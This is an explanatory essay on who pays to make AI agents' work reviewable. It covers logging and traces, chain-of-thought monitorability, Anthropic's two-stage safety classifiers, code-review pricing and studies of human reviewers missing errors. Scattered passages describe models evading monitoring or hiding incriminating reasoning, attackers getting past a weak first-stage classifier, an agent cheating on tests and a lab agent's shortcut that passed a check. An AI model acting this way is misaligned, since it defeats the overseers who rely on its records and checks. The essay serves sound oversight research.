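# Who pays to make AI agents' work reviewable when firms compete on speed and price

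## What makes an AI agent's work reviewable, and where do the costs come from?

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as databases, web browsers and payment systems, with little human direction between steps. Most current agents run on large language models. An agent's work is reviewable when someone else can find out what the agent did, on what basis, and whether the result is right. To do that, a reviewer needs evidence left by the work, such as logs, test results, sources and stated reasons. Producing, storing and reading this evidence takes time and money, so a firm that skips these steps can often deliver sooner and charge less.

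Before a company pays a supplier's invoice, someone compares it with the purchase order (what the company agreed to buy) and the goods receipt (what arrived). Accountants call this three-way matching. The work is dull, frequent and bound by rules, which makes it an obvious job to give an AI agent. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) includes an agent for it in its catalogue of business agents. If a company let such an agent match invoices and approve payments, and it approved $45,000 for a consultancy, a reviewer would need to determine whether that approval was right.

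### What a reviewer can find out about one invoice

*TRACE*, a paper by three Amazon researchers (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026), constructs a case very close to this one, except that the agent advises a clerk on the approval route and does not release the money itself. The agent's final answer is that all validation checks passed and the invoice can go through ordinary accounts-payable approval. A reviewer who has only that answer can confirm that the supplier exists and that the sum agrees with the invoice, and will see nothing wrong in it.

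The trace, a time-ordered record of the agent's model calls, tool calls, inputs and outputs, is more useful. It contains five tool calls, all of which ran without error. The agent opened the company's written payment procedure, under which invoices below $50,000 take the standard route. It looked up the supplier, and the database returned a field marking the supplier for procurement review. It looked up the purchase order, where procurement approval was still pending. The procedure mentioned neither field, so the agent did nothing about them. It then found a valid contract and $127,500 left in the budget, and declared the invoice fine. A reviewer would question the two flags but couldn't tell from the trace alone whether they mattered, because the payment did comply with the procedure as the agent read it.

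The agent never opened the policy that settles the question. That policy, in force since October 2024, lowered the threshold for professional services to $25,000. Above that amount, the procurement office must approve, the file must contain three competitive quotes or an approved reason for not having them, and the legal team must review the contract. The procedure dated from the previous January. If the trace includes the procedure's name and date, the reviewer can compare it with the current policy and see the fault. If the evidence also includes a re-runnable check (a short program that applies the current rule to the amount and the approval status), the reviewer can run it on this invoice and then on every other invoice since October.

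All of this assumes that the trace is accurate. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) consider what different kinds of records can establish about an agent that does three-way matching, which compares orders, invoices and receipts. They argue from the structure of the records and did not run an experiment. If the agent reports on its own exceptions each month, a duplicate invoice turns up only if the agent noticed it. If the provider keeps logs, the agent no longer controls the record, but an operator with access to the machine can still rewrite it. A rule engine that repeats the matching from the original documents catches the duplicate regardless of what the agent reported, and a log whose fingerprints are held by an outside party will expose later tampering.

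A log can also be authentic but incomplete. Yue Zhao's *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose signed log lists three outgoing emails while the company's mail gateway recorded four. The signature authenticates the three entries but doesn't show that one is missing. Zhao also reports a test in which a protected log kept by the agent's own software exposed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28. For invoices, the bank's list of payments already provides an outside record, and comparing the agent's log with it costs little.

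Payments also need evidence that has little to do with matching. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) lists proof that the agent had authority to pay, that the payment was within budget and followed policy, that the payee is correct, and that the books agree afterwards.

### How reviewing differs from explaining and from watching

The idea of reviewability predates current AI agents. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) proposed it as a way to hold automated decisions to account, borrowing from administrative law, which governs how public bodies make decisions. A court can't see into an official's mind, so it reviews a decision by examining what information the official had, which rules applied and what reasons the official gave. The paper proposed keeping records that would support the same kind of inquiry into a machine's decision. It defined the decision-making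 process to include people as well as software, and to run from the system's conception through its use and consequences to any later investigation.

The width matters in the $45,000 case because the error arose when somebody changed a policy but nobody updated the procedure to match. A perfect account of the language model's computation would have shown that the model correctly followed an outdated document.

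That is one reason Cobbe and colleagues consider explaining the model insufficient. Another is that nobody can yet do it well. Hadfield and Koh (2025) write in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey for economists, that how and why neural networks work is still largely mysterious. Reviewability avoids much of this problem because a reviewer can compare an invoice with a policy without knowing anything about the network's parameters.

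Agents produce a running text of intermediate reasoning that resembles an explanation. This text belongs in the evidence, but Kolt (2026) cautions in *Governing AI Agents* that it may not reflect how the agent reached its decision. The safest way to use a stated reason is as a pointer to something a reviewer can check. If the agent writes "The procedure allows it under $50,000", a reviewer can look up the procedure and find that it is out of date, whether or not that reason influenced what the agent did.

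Zhao separates an agent's records by when they exist: the configuration before a run, the steps so far during it, and the full record afterwards. A reviewer can learn from the configuration what the agent could do, such as pay any supplier without limit. Someone following the steps live can stop a bad payment, but has to be there for every payment. Reviewers of the finished record can wait, check only a sample, or return to it a year later for an audit. The same log often serves for both live monitoring and later review, but the two require very different staffing.

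### Four costs

Producing evidence takes compute. Recording tool calls adds almost nothing to the cost, because every call already passes through the agent's software. Stating reasons, attaching sources, running checks and going over the match a second time all take extra work, and that cost grows with every invoice. Other production costs come upfront, such as writing the matching rules as a program or routing payments through a gateway that keeps its own record, with smaller costs whenever the rules change. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* found no common standard for the format of payment evidence, so for now each vendor or deployer has to design its own.

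Keeping evidence requires storage, and Cobbe and colleagues also count privacy and security among the costs. A trace of invoice work contains bank details, negotiated prices and staff names, which makes the log another target for theft. Storage costs grow with the number of tasks and how long the company keeps each record, while access controls for the archive are mostly a one-time expense. Zhao proposes limiting the independent record to the fields that the check requires, and restricting access and retention. This is sensible, but a reviewer may later need a field that seemed useless when the record was made. In one of Zhao's teaching examples, nobody can establish whether an email had approval, because the agent's entry lacks an identifier and the approval server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration.

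Reading costs time, and here abundance does harm. Cobbe and colleagues warn of information overload, and Kolt passes on a concern among OpenAI researchers that agents may produce thousands of words per action, more than a user can keep up with. A second agent can do the reading for less. The saving is partly an illusion if both agents run on the same model, because they will tend to miss the same things. Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a formula from survey sampling to put a ceiling on this. If *n* reviewers have errors with correlation *ρ*, they are worth

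*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent reviewers. At a correlation of 0.5 the figure never exceeds two, however many copies the company pays for. A plain program that repeats the match escapes most of the problem, though only for faults that someone thought to write a rule about.

When a payment must wait for a person's approval, the company also loses some of the speed it bought the agent for. Kolt argues more generally that relying too heavily on human oversight undermines the purpose of using agents. Approving a defined batch at once, such as all invoices under a set amount from existing suppliers, shortens the wait, and Zhao argues that this can still be checked as long as the approver specifies what is covered. Requiring approval for every item is slower and may also make review worse, since people who approve items all day are prone to stop looking. Reviewers can't tell from the log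 what the approver understood, because it records only that someone approved from a certain account.

The four costs fit into a line of arithmetic. For a company that runs *N* tasks, the average overhead per task is

*F*/*N* + *p* + *k* + *s·r* + *h·w*

where *F* is everything paid once, *p* and *k* are the costs of producing and keeping the evidence for one task, *r* is the cost of reading it, *s* is the share of tasks that anyone reads, *w* is the cost of a wait, and *h* is the share of tasks that wait for approval.

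A large deployer spreads *F* over more tasks, so the same standard of evidence costs a small one more per task. The company pays *p* and *k* on every task, including the great majority that nobody will ever question, because it cannot know in advance which invoice an auditor will pick. It can choose *s* and *h*, however, and a company in a hurry can push both towards zero without changing the log, while still truthfully saying that it records every action. Companies under competitive pressure therefore seem most likely to cut spending on reading and waiting first.

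### Who pays and who gains

Several parties are involved when an AI agent processes invoices. The model developer trains the language model. The agent vendor, sometimes the same company, builds a product on that model and sells it. The deployer runs the agent, and the customer buys what the deployer produces. If a bookkeeping firm runs the agent for a manufacturer, the manufacturer is the customer. If the manufacturer runs the agent on its own invoices, it is both deployer and customer. The agent's mistakes can also hurt outsiders who have no contract with anyone about the agent.

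No single party holds all the evidence. Hadfield and Koh describe how downstream firms add their own data to a developer's base model and change its behaviour, and how filters and mostly hidden instructions then shape the output. In the invoice case, the developer knows most about the model, the vendor decides what the trace records, and only the deployer has both the old procedure and the new policy. If the vendor's product does not export a full trace, the deployer cannot review the work properly, even if it is willing to pay for the reading.

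The benefits of reviewable work go to parties other than those who bear its costs. A vendor that spends engineering time on complete traces helps the deployer survive an audit, but recovers the cost only if deployers will pay more for the product. A deployer that keeps good records helps a supplier dispute a refused payment, possibly against the deployer itself. In the case that Zhao and colleagues constructed, internal audit catches the payment after the fact and the finding goes on the clerk's record. The clerk, who followed the agent's instructions and had no say over what the trace contained, now fears a bad performance review.

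It also matters who pays the reviewer, and better logging cannot substitute for a reviewer's independence. Ghanem and Al-Bander observe that companies today pay for most outside audits of their own algorithms. They reserve their highest grade of independence for auditors whom someone else appoints and pays.

Part of this problem is what economists call an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so those inside have little reason to count it. The rule requiring three quotes protects, among others, the rival consultancies that might have won the work. When the agent skips the rule, they lose a chance they never hear about, and none of their loss appears in the deployer's accounts. Kolt worries more generally that an agent may serve its user faithfully at the expense of third parties.

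The customer has a different problem, because much of what agents do is a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it. Car repair is the usual example. Kolt, without using the term, describes a company that hires an outside engineer but lacks the knowledge to tell whether the engineer complied with the safety standards. The manufacturer sees that payments go out on time and suppliers don't complain, but it would see the same if the agent had checked nothing, at least until an audit. Evidence could let the manufacturer tell whether the agent did the checks, but only if it pays someone to read it. Otherwise, a vendor whose agent skips the checks can charge less for what looks like the same service.

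## How much does reviewability cost?

A vendor whose agent skips checks can charge less, and the savings depend on which checks it skips. Published figures for the cost of checking range from about 1% of the compute bill to several times the price of the work itself. At the low end, a small program scores the agent's existing text for signs of trouble. At the high end, a team of other agents checks the finished job for mistakes, and then a person checks it again.

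Most of these figures come from software development and from model developers' own safety work, so they apply only roughly to a job like invoice matching.

### Reasoning that a reviewer can use

Recording an agent's tool calls costs almost nothing, but a usable account of its reasoning can cost more. An agent's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before acting, which a person or a second model can monitor for signs that something has gone wrong. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) examined what a developer gives up to keep the chain of thought informative.

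OpenAI built 13 evaluations spanning 24 environments, in which a monitor model sees some of what an agent produced and has to predict something about the agent's behaviour. Some evaluations make one change to the agent's surroundings, such as adding a hint to a question, and test whether the monitor can tell from the chain of thought that the change affected the answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, which human experts list in advance, and the monitor has to work out which one the agent used. The rest concern a measurable property of the result, such as whether the agent cheated on a coding task. The score is the share of true cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of clean cases it doesn't flag, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

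In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Longer chains also tended to be more informative, which suggests that a developer could make models easier to monitor by paying for them to think longer.

OpenAI trained a family of models, the largest with about a hundred times the pretraining compute of the smallest, and gave them all the same further training on maths, science and coding. It then ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared them at equal capability. A small model at high reasoning effort could match a large one at low effort, and its reasoning was easier to monitor. But it needed more inference compute, the compute used to run a model after training. OpenAI calls this extra compute a monitorability tax.

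A hypothetical example shows how the tax arises. The compute needed to produce one token (a word or part of a word) is roughly proportional to the size of the model. If a small model is a quarter the size of a large one but writes eight times as many tokens, it uses about twice the compute. Models produce tokens one after another, so even if the small model produces each token twice as fast, the user waits four times as long. OpenAI left waiting time out of its comparison, though it might matter more than compute to a firm that competes on speed.

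The tax can also be a loss of capability. The developer could have used the extra compute to let the large model think for longer and get more answers right. It gives up that improvement when it chooses the small model, though OpenAI describes the loss as small.

The direction of this trade-off seems more certain than its size. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one mid-sized model was well off the trend. The capability tests covered maths, science and coding, close to what the models had trained on, so the trade-off might be different for an agent that handles payments.

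Developers may also have to spend more for the same quality of evidence if newer models leave less of it in their chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor. It had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. Most of the evidence came from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show that the model hides much in ordinary runs.

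One way to reduce the cost might be to train models directly for monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that rewards a chain of thought for retaining information about the output. The method restored much of the lost monitorability in models that the researchers had deliberately degraded, and it made ordinary models more monitorable too. If this works on the largest models, developers could pay part of the cost once, during training, and spread it over every later run.

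The other is to ask the agent about its work afterwards. OpenAI tried follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" while the model's earlier reasoning was still in its context. Monitors did better when they could read the model's reasoning about the question, particularly if it had reasoned only briefly the first time. Reading only its answer helped less. These results are preliminary, but the approach is commercially attractive because the deployer pays for extra reasoning only on the tasks it decides to examine.

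### Storage is cheap, but using the archive may not be

*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) considers a bank that uses agents to take on new clients. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that if the bank logs every model call, reasoning step and tool call, the data becomes too expensive to retain and process in practice. They don't estimate the cost.

Storing logs is unlikely to be the main cost of making agents' work reviewable. Suppose one agent run produces ten million tokens of logs, a generous figure that allows for each model call repeating much of the earlier conversation. That is about 40 megabytes of text, which would cost about 7 cents to store for seven years at an assumed 2 cents per gigabyte per month. Screenshots would take more space, but storing the text costs little compared with a run that costs a few dollars.

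Processing is more likely to be the main cost. Someone has to make the archive searchable, remove or protect personal data, and match up records from several systems. Srikumar and Nguyen note that the bank's data sits with different companies that don't share it. A common format for traces would help, and they recommend one with privacy rules built in from the start.

They also recommend logging in less detail where little is at stake, and point to network security, where engineers may record only one packet of data in a thousand. Sampling works for studying traffic in general, but an auditor who asks about one $45,000 payment needs the trace of that payment. If the calculation is right about how cheap text is to store, a deployer may do better to keep nearly everything and save money by reviewing less of it.

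### How automated checking fell from 24% to 1%

The best-documented fall in the cost of checking comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, programs that monitor conversations with its Claude models and block attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They detect misuse and don't check whether an agent did its job correctly, but the same economics apply to any check that has to run on everything.

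Anthropic reported that the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers increased compute costs by 23.7%. One classifier read the user's prompt and another read the model's response, so together they read about as much text as the main model handled. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated the overhead by counting the tokens in that text. When a checker reads everything, the percentage overhead is roughly the checker's price divided by the main model's price. A checker that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict costs more.

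In January 2026 Anthropic described a replacement that adds only about 1%. It saves money by using two stages. A cheap check examines every conversation, and an expensive one examines only those that the cheap check flags. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the arithmetic:

average cost = cost of the cheap check + flagged share × cost of the expensive check

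Many false alarms are acceptable in the cheap check, because a flag only sends the conversation on for a closer look. Dangerous requests are also rare, so the flagged share in the formula is mostly harmless traffic.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested several designs by paying people to attack each one and counting the attacks that got detailed answers to most of a set of forbidden questions.

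| Design | Compute for checking (first row = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries |
|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompt and response | 100 | 0.0187 |
| One check on the whole conversation | 150 | 0.0089 |
| Small model, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then a larger model | 3.5 | 0.0051 |

In the third design, the small model cost about a third as much as the larger one and flagged about 10% of traffic. If a check by the larger model costs 1, the average cost is 1/3 + 0.1, or about 0.43. The small model accounts for 77% of that because it checks all the traffic, while the larger one checks only what is flagged.

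The two-stage arrangement accounts for only part of the fall from 150 to 27.8. Replacing the larger checker with a newer, more efficient one cut the cost by a factor of three without any change in routing. The second stage accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8, somewhat less than the formula predicts.

The final design cut the computation in the first stage to almost nothing by using a linear probe. The probe takes the numbers a language model already computes for each token, called activations, multiplies them by fixed weights and adds them up to give a score. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, would take about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate checker with four billion parameters would take about eight billion. With the first term of the formula close to zero and 5.5% of traffic flagged, the average falls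 to about 0.055, an eighth of the previous design's average. 3.5% of the original 23.7% overhead is about 0.8%, which fits Anthropic's figure of roughly 1%.

The cheapest design also held up best under attack, so Anthropic didn't have to give up safety to save money. That may not be true everywhere, because a probe needs the model's activations, which a developer has but a deployer renting the model over the internet usually does not. The deployer would have to use a small model or a set of rules for its first stage, and so would pay more or catch less.

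The first check also has to flag a case before a stronger check is applied. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that an attacker who can get a weak first model to classify a prompt as harmless with high confidence will never face the stronger model. Honest mistakes can also get past the first check, because an invoice approved under an outdated procedure looks like any other approved invoice. In the $45,000 case, nobody had written a rule to send flagged suppliers and pending approvals to a person, though it would have cost almost nothing to run.

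Checks on agents' actions may also stay more expensive. OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all of its outside customers' tool-using work with GPT-6 Astra. It called the compute cost significant but gave no number.

### The price of a second opinion

Checking work often means redoing much of it. The price of this is easiest to see in code, because companies now sell automated code review. The unit of review is the pull request, a proposed change to a software project that others can check before it becomes part of the code.

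Anthropic launched a service called Code Review in March 2026. Several agents examine a pull request in parallel, each looking for a different type of fault. The service then checks the suspected faults against how the code behaves to remove false alarms, ranks the rest, and posts comments. A person still decides whether to approve the pull request. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* put the average review at $15 to $25 and around 20 minutes, and the company's documentation still gave both figures in October 2026.

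Anthropic runs its code review service on nearly all of its own pull requests. The share that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. This figure comes from the company selling the service, and it counts comments rather than faults that would have caused harm. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as wrong, but an engineer who thinks a comment is useless may ignore it rather than mark it as wrong.

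The service averaged 7.5 findings on changes of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 on changes of under 50. If every review cost $20, a finding would cost less than $3 on a large change and $40 on a small one. The real gap is narrower because larger reviews cost more, but it still suggests that a company short of money should review the big changes first. Anthropic's own best example, however, is a one-line change to a live service that looked routine but would have broken the system that checks users' identities. The engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it.

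Developers often update a pull request several times before it is ready. If each review costs $20, a customer that pays for a review of every update could spend $100 after five updates. Customers can set a monthly spending cap. Once they reach it, the service skips the review and leaves a comment explaining why, but developers can still merge the change.

Other companies charge far less. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used to sell its Bugbot reviewer for $40 per user per month. Cursor's *Updates to Bugbot for Teams and Individuals* (2026) replaced the subscription with payment by use, at an average of $1.00 to $1.50 per run, for customers renewing after 8 June. Greptile charges $1 for a basic review and $3 for a more thorough one, according to Qodex's *Greptile Review and Alternatives (2026)* (2026), a guide by another vendor. Sacra's *CodeRabbit* lists that company's plans at $24 and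 $48 per user per month. For a developer who opens 20 pull requests a month and has each one reviewed once, the bill would look like this:

| Service | Monthly cost for 20 reviews |
|---|---|
| Anthropic Code Review | $300–500 |
| Cursor Bugbot | $20–30 |
| Greptile | $20 basic, $60 more thorough |
| CodeRabbit | $24 or $48, a flat fee |

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic debuts extremely efficient but pricey code checking tool for developers* (2026) made the comparison with CodeRabbit on launch day. The comparison is a little unfair because the products do different amounts of work. Codacy, which sells a competing tool, acknowledges in its *AI Code Review Cost Simulator* (2026) that the simulator's prices can't show whether a $15 to $25 review finds proportionally more real bugs than a $1.25 one.

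GitHub's Copilot reviews have no comparable price. Since 1 June 2026, GitHub has charged for the model's tokens and for the computing time of the system that runs each review (GitHub, 2026). GitHub chooses the model automatically and doesn't disclose which one it used (*How model pricing works*), so a customer can't calculate the cost in advance.

Of the five vendors that Codacy compared, three changed their billing between April and June 2026. Cursor and GitHub both moved towards charging by use, and that change could matter as much as the prices. Under a flat fee, one more review costs the customer nothing, and the vendor pays for the compute. When the vendor charges by use, every review appears on the bill, and a manager can see how much the company would save by skipping some.

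### Waiting, and outside assessors

A 20-minute review wastes little time if the agent can work on something else in the meantime. But if each change builds on the previous one and the agent waits every time, reviews alone limit it to 24 changes in an eight-hour day. Human reviewers can take much longer, especially when agents produce changes faster than people can read them. Checking in two stages reduces both the cost and the average wait. If one task in ten goes to a 20-minute review, the average delay is two minutes, though a customer whose task is reviewed still waits the full 20.

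Outside assessors are a separate expense. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, has proposed examining how developers use agents inside their own companies, including whether those agents could do serious harm without being caught. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for this work. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and tokens to run them. The developers therefore cover at least some of the compute, but METR must pay its staff from other sources.

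METR avoids one conflict of interest by refusing fees, but it still relies on developers for access. The cost of such an assessment depends more on how many questions the assessor investigates than on how many tasks the agents perform, so it is the greatest burden for small developers.

### What one accepted change costs

An illustrative example puts these prices together. Suppose an agent's attempt at a code change costs $5, a machine review costs $20 and a person's review costs $25, or fifteen minutes at $100 an hour. The team accepts 80% of the changes. It has to pay for the rejected attempts as well, so each accepted change costs

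(5 + 20 + 25) / 0.8 = $62.50

Now suppose the team runs a 50-cent check on every change and sends only a tenth of them to the machine and human reviewers. The cost becomes

(5 + 0.50 + 0.1 × 45) / 0.8 = $12.50

With no review and the same acceptance rate, an accepted change would cost $6.25. Full review makes it ten times as expensive, and two-stage review makes it twice as expensive. A competitor that reviews nothing still has a cost advantage over the two-stage team, but a much smaller one than over a team that does full review.

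The price of the first check hardly affects the result. If it costs $1.25, about the price of a Bugbot run, the two-stage cost per accepted change rises only to $13.44. The share of changes the check flags has a much larger effect. Each accepted change costs $18.13 if the check flags a fifth of changes, and $35 if it flags half. Reviewing every change remains expensive even with cheaper machine review. If a $1.25 machine review replaces the $20 one and a person still reads every change, each accepted change costs $39.06, and 80% of that is the person's time.

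The weakest assumption is that the acceptance rate stays at 80% and the accepted changes are just as good, because someone still has to find the bad 20%. Suppose 20 of 100 changes are faulty and a full review catches every fault. In the two-stage system, only ten changes get a full review. Even if the cheap check flags only faulty changes for review, ten other faulty changes go in. The $12.50 is then the cost of each sound change, and the team has ten faults to fix later. If the check is no better than random selection, the reviewers catch about two faults and 18 get through.

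| Policy for 100 changes | Spending | Faults missed | Total if a missed fault costs $100 | Total if it costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $500 | 20 | $2,500 | $20,500 |
| Two stages, random choice | $1,000 | 18 | $2,800 | $19,000 |
| Two stages, perfect choice | $1,000 | 10 | $2,000 | $11,000 |
| Full review | $5,000 | 0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

If the check chooses perfectly, the two-stage system is the cheapest policy whenever a missed fault costs between $50 and $400. If it chooses at random, the system is never the cheapest, because the team would save money by reviewing nothing when a missed fault costs less than $225 and by reviewing everything when it costs more. The team can still use a random sample to estimate how often its agent goes wrong, which may be worth paying for, but reviewing the sample doesn't stop many faults.

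Managing by cost per accepted change is also risky, because the number falls when reviewers become careless. A team that accepts all 100 changes unread can report a cost of $5 each, and counting the 20 faulty ones lowers that average. Those faults cost money later, perhaps for another department or a customer.

The cost of real faults varies far more than the table allows. A mistake in an internal report may cost nothing, while the broken identity check at Anthropic could have cost much more than $1,000. This supports Srikumar and Nguyen's advice to match the level of monitoring to the stakes. In practice, every change to certain systems would get a full review, whatever the cheap check finds.

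The thresholds also depend on full review catching every fault. If reviewers catch only half the faults in the changes they examine, then even with a perfect first check, a missed fault has to cost more than $800, instead of $400, before reviewing everything saves money.

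## Does the evidence help reviewers catch errors?

Review is worth paying for only if reviewers find errors. In several recent experiments, people checking AI output caught only about half of the errors, and giving them better evidence often didn't change that share.

### People reading traces

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web for a user and lists its steps beside screenshots. They ran three studies with twelve people in each, all employees of a large technology firm.

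In the first study, one task was to work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six of them the agent had estimated a youth price it couldn't find. Three participants noticed, but none of the three reached the right answer. In another task, a participant accepted a pizza order because the log listed three items added to the cart, although the cart held only two.

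The second study tried shorter summaries of the trace. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. However, each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

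The third study compared the ordinary display with one that built the checklist into the trace, this time balancing the tasks. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which is two more correct judgements out of 48. Judging by the published averages, participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the whole gain came from accepting two more right answers. With the new display, people who found an error took 230 seconds instead of 271, but those who missed one were more confident in their mistake, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. A modest improvement in catching errors could easily go undetected in a study this small.

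A second experiment found a similar pattern. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates a model's answers to science and maths questions that most of them couldn't solve. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each one they judged correctly. Each group of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation.

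| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces persuade people without informing them, but their results are slightly more favorable to traces than that. People who saw a trace accepted no more wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, and they accepted more right ones, so their overall accuracy was higher (60.4% versus 53.8%).

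Suppose an agent produces 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and reviewers behave as they did in this experiment. With no explanation, they accept 54 wrong answers and reject 356 right ones. With a trace, they still accept 54 wrong answers but reject only 225 right ones. The trace saves the firm a lot of needless rework, which might be reason enough to pay for it, but customers receive the same number of errors.

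Arguments on both sides would reduce the 54 to 47. That was the best result in the experiment, but the difference is about seven judgements out of roughly a hundred, so chance could explain it. Trying it would take only one more model call per task.

Missing steps are especially hard to spot. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), readers failed to notice omitted reasoning in nearly 60% of cases, and they trusted the incomplete explanations almost as much as sound ones. The $45,000 invoice also involved a missing step, because the agent never opened the policy that settled the question.

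Experts miss errors too. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and had experts check the assessments. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 outputs were wrong, experts would catch 22 errors, miss 28 and raise 95 false alarms. The experts changed their own ratings about as often when the AI was wrong (21%) as when it was right (17%), so some of them apparently saw a problem but didn't change their rating.

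Reviewers can even disagree about what a trace contains. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), two people independently judged whether agents had verified their work, and their agreement scored 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. If a contract requires an agent to check its own work, the customer might struggle to prove from the trace that it didn't.

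Conditions for catching errors are probably worse in ordinary work than in these experiments. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises interviews in which seventeen developers said they relied on spot-checking and rules of thumb to oversee agents. It also cites a small study of software engineers whose attention fell as the task went on.

### Auditing, watching and steering in a laboratory

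Traces are still useful, because some errors are invisible without them. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Scientists there were testing whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex could do routine analysis in a way that a scientist would accept. The report follows a few cases closely and doesn't estimate how often errors occur.

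In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a light was on and when it was off. The normal method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the permitted margin and passed, but a less typical fly would have given a wrong answer. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had reached the number.

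Auditing afterwards worked here, but it can't prevent harm that has already happened, and it can take a lot of reading. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. At 240 words a minute, a reviewer would need half an hour to read them, which would cost $50 at $100 an hour.

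Agents work quickly and change their plans as they go, which makes them hard to watch live, although doing so could catch a mistake sooner. The laboratory's scientists didn't watch continuously. Ryo, the lead researcher, used a simple plot to check whether an analysis still made sense. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so the line for one leg should rise as the line for the other falls. If it doesn't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. An expert can check this in a few seconds, far less time than it takes to read a log.

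Reviewers can't catch every error by looking at the plot. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The lines still alternate, and the plot looks right.

Steering means giving the agent instructions and limits before it starts. The team disagreed about how much to put in the prompt. With a short prompt, the agent had to choose its own method and sometimes chose badly, but a long one could specify so much of the method that the agent had little left to work out. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, while the long one used more tokens and so cost more to run. Detailed instructions also take an expert time to write, and the expert has to guess which mistakes the agent will make.

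Better agents won't necessarily make errors easier to catch. Passi and Singh point out that people become complacent about a system that is nearly always right, so they are less likely to notice its rare failures.

### Machine reviewers and shared mistakes

A machine reviewer can read the whole trace every time, for about $1 to $25 per code change at current prices. It can also find many errors. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes a report in *The Economist* on an AI verifier that found at least one severe error in 842 of 1,000 AI-written economics papers.

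Somebody then has to sort through the findings. The same report describes how several AI models and a human reviewer checked 100 papers that leading journals had accepted. They flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, though only one paper in ten contained a grave error. The report also cites an experiment by Alexis Akira Toda, an economist at Emory University, on papers in economic theory. Toda found that AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw but can't yet reliably replace the person who suspects it.

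Machine review looks worse than human review in one comparison. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,109 pull requests written by coding agents. Projects merged 45.2% of those on which only machines had commented (127 of 281), compared with 68.4% of those on which only people had commented (804 of 1,176).

Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show machine review caused the lower rate. The reviewers weren't assigned at random. Maintainers may spend their time on the changes they want and leave the rest to a bot. An abandoned project would also have machine comments and few merges. In line with this, 19.9% of the machine-only changes were still open, compared with 10.0% of the human-only ones.

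The merge rate is also a poor measure of review, because a reviewer who catches more faults should reject more changes. A fair test would assign reviewers at random and count the faults that turn up after merging.

Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that the machines' comments were mostly noise. They searched the comments for keywords that indicate serious problems, such as crashes or security holes. In 60% of the 98 abandoned machine-only changes, fewer than a third of the comments contained such a keyword. But they didn't run the same analysis on merged changes, where the comments may have been just as noisy. An earlier study they cite provides more direct evidence. Developers in that study acted on 60% of human comments, but on 0.9% to 19.2% of comments from review agents, depending on the agent.

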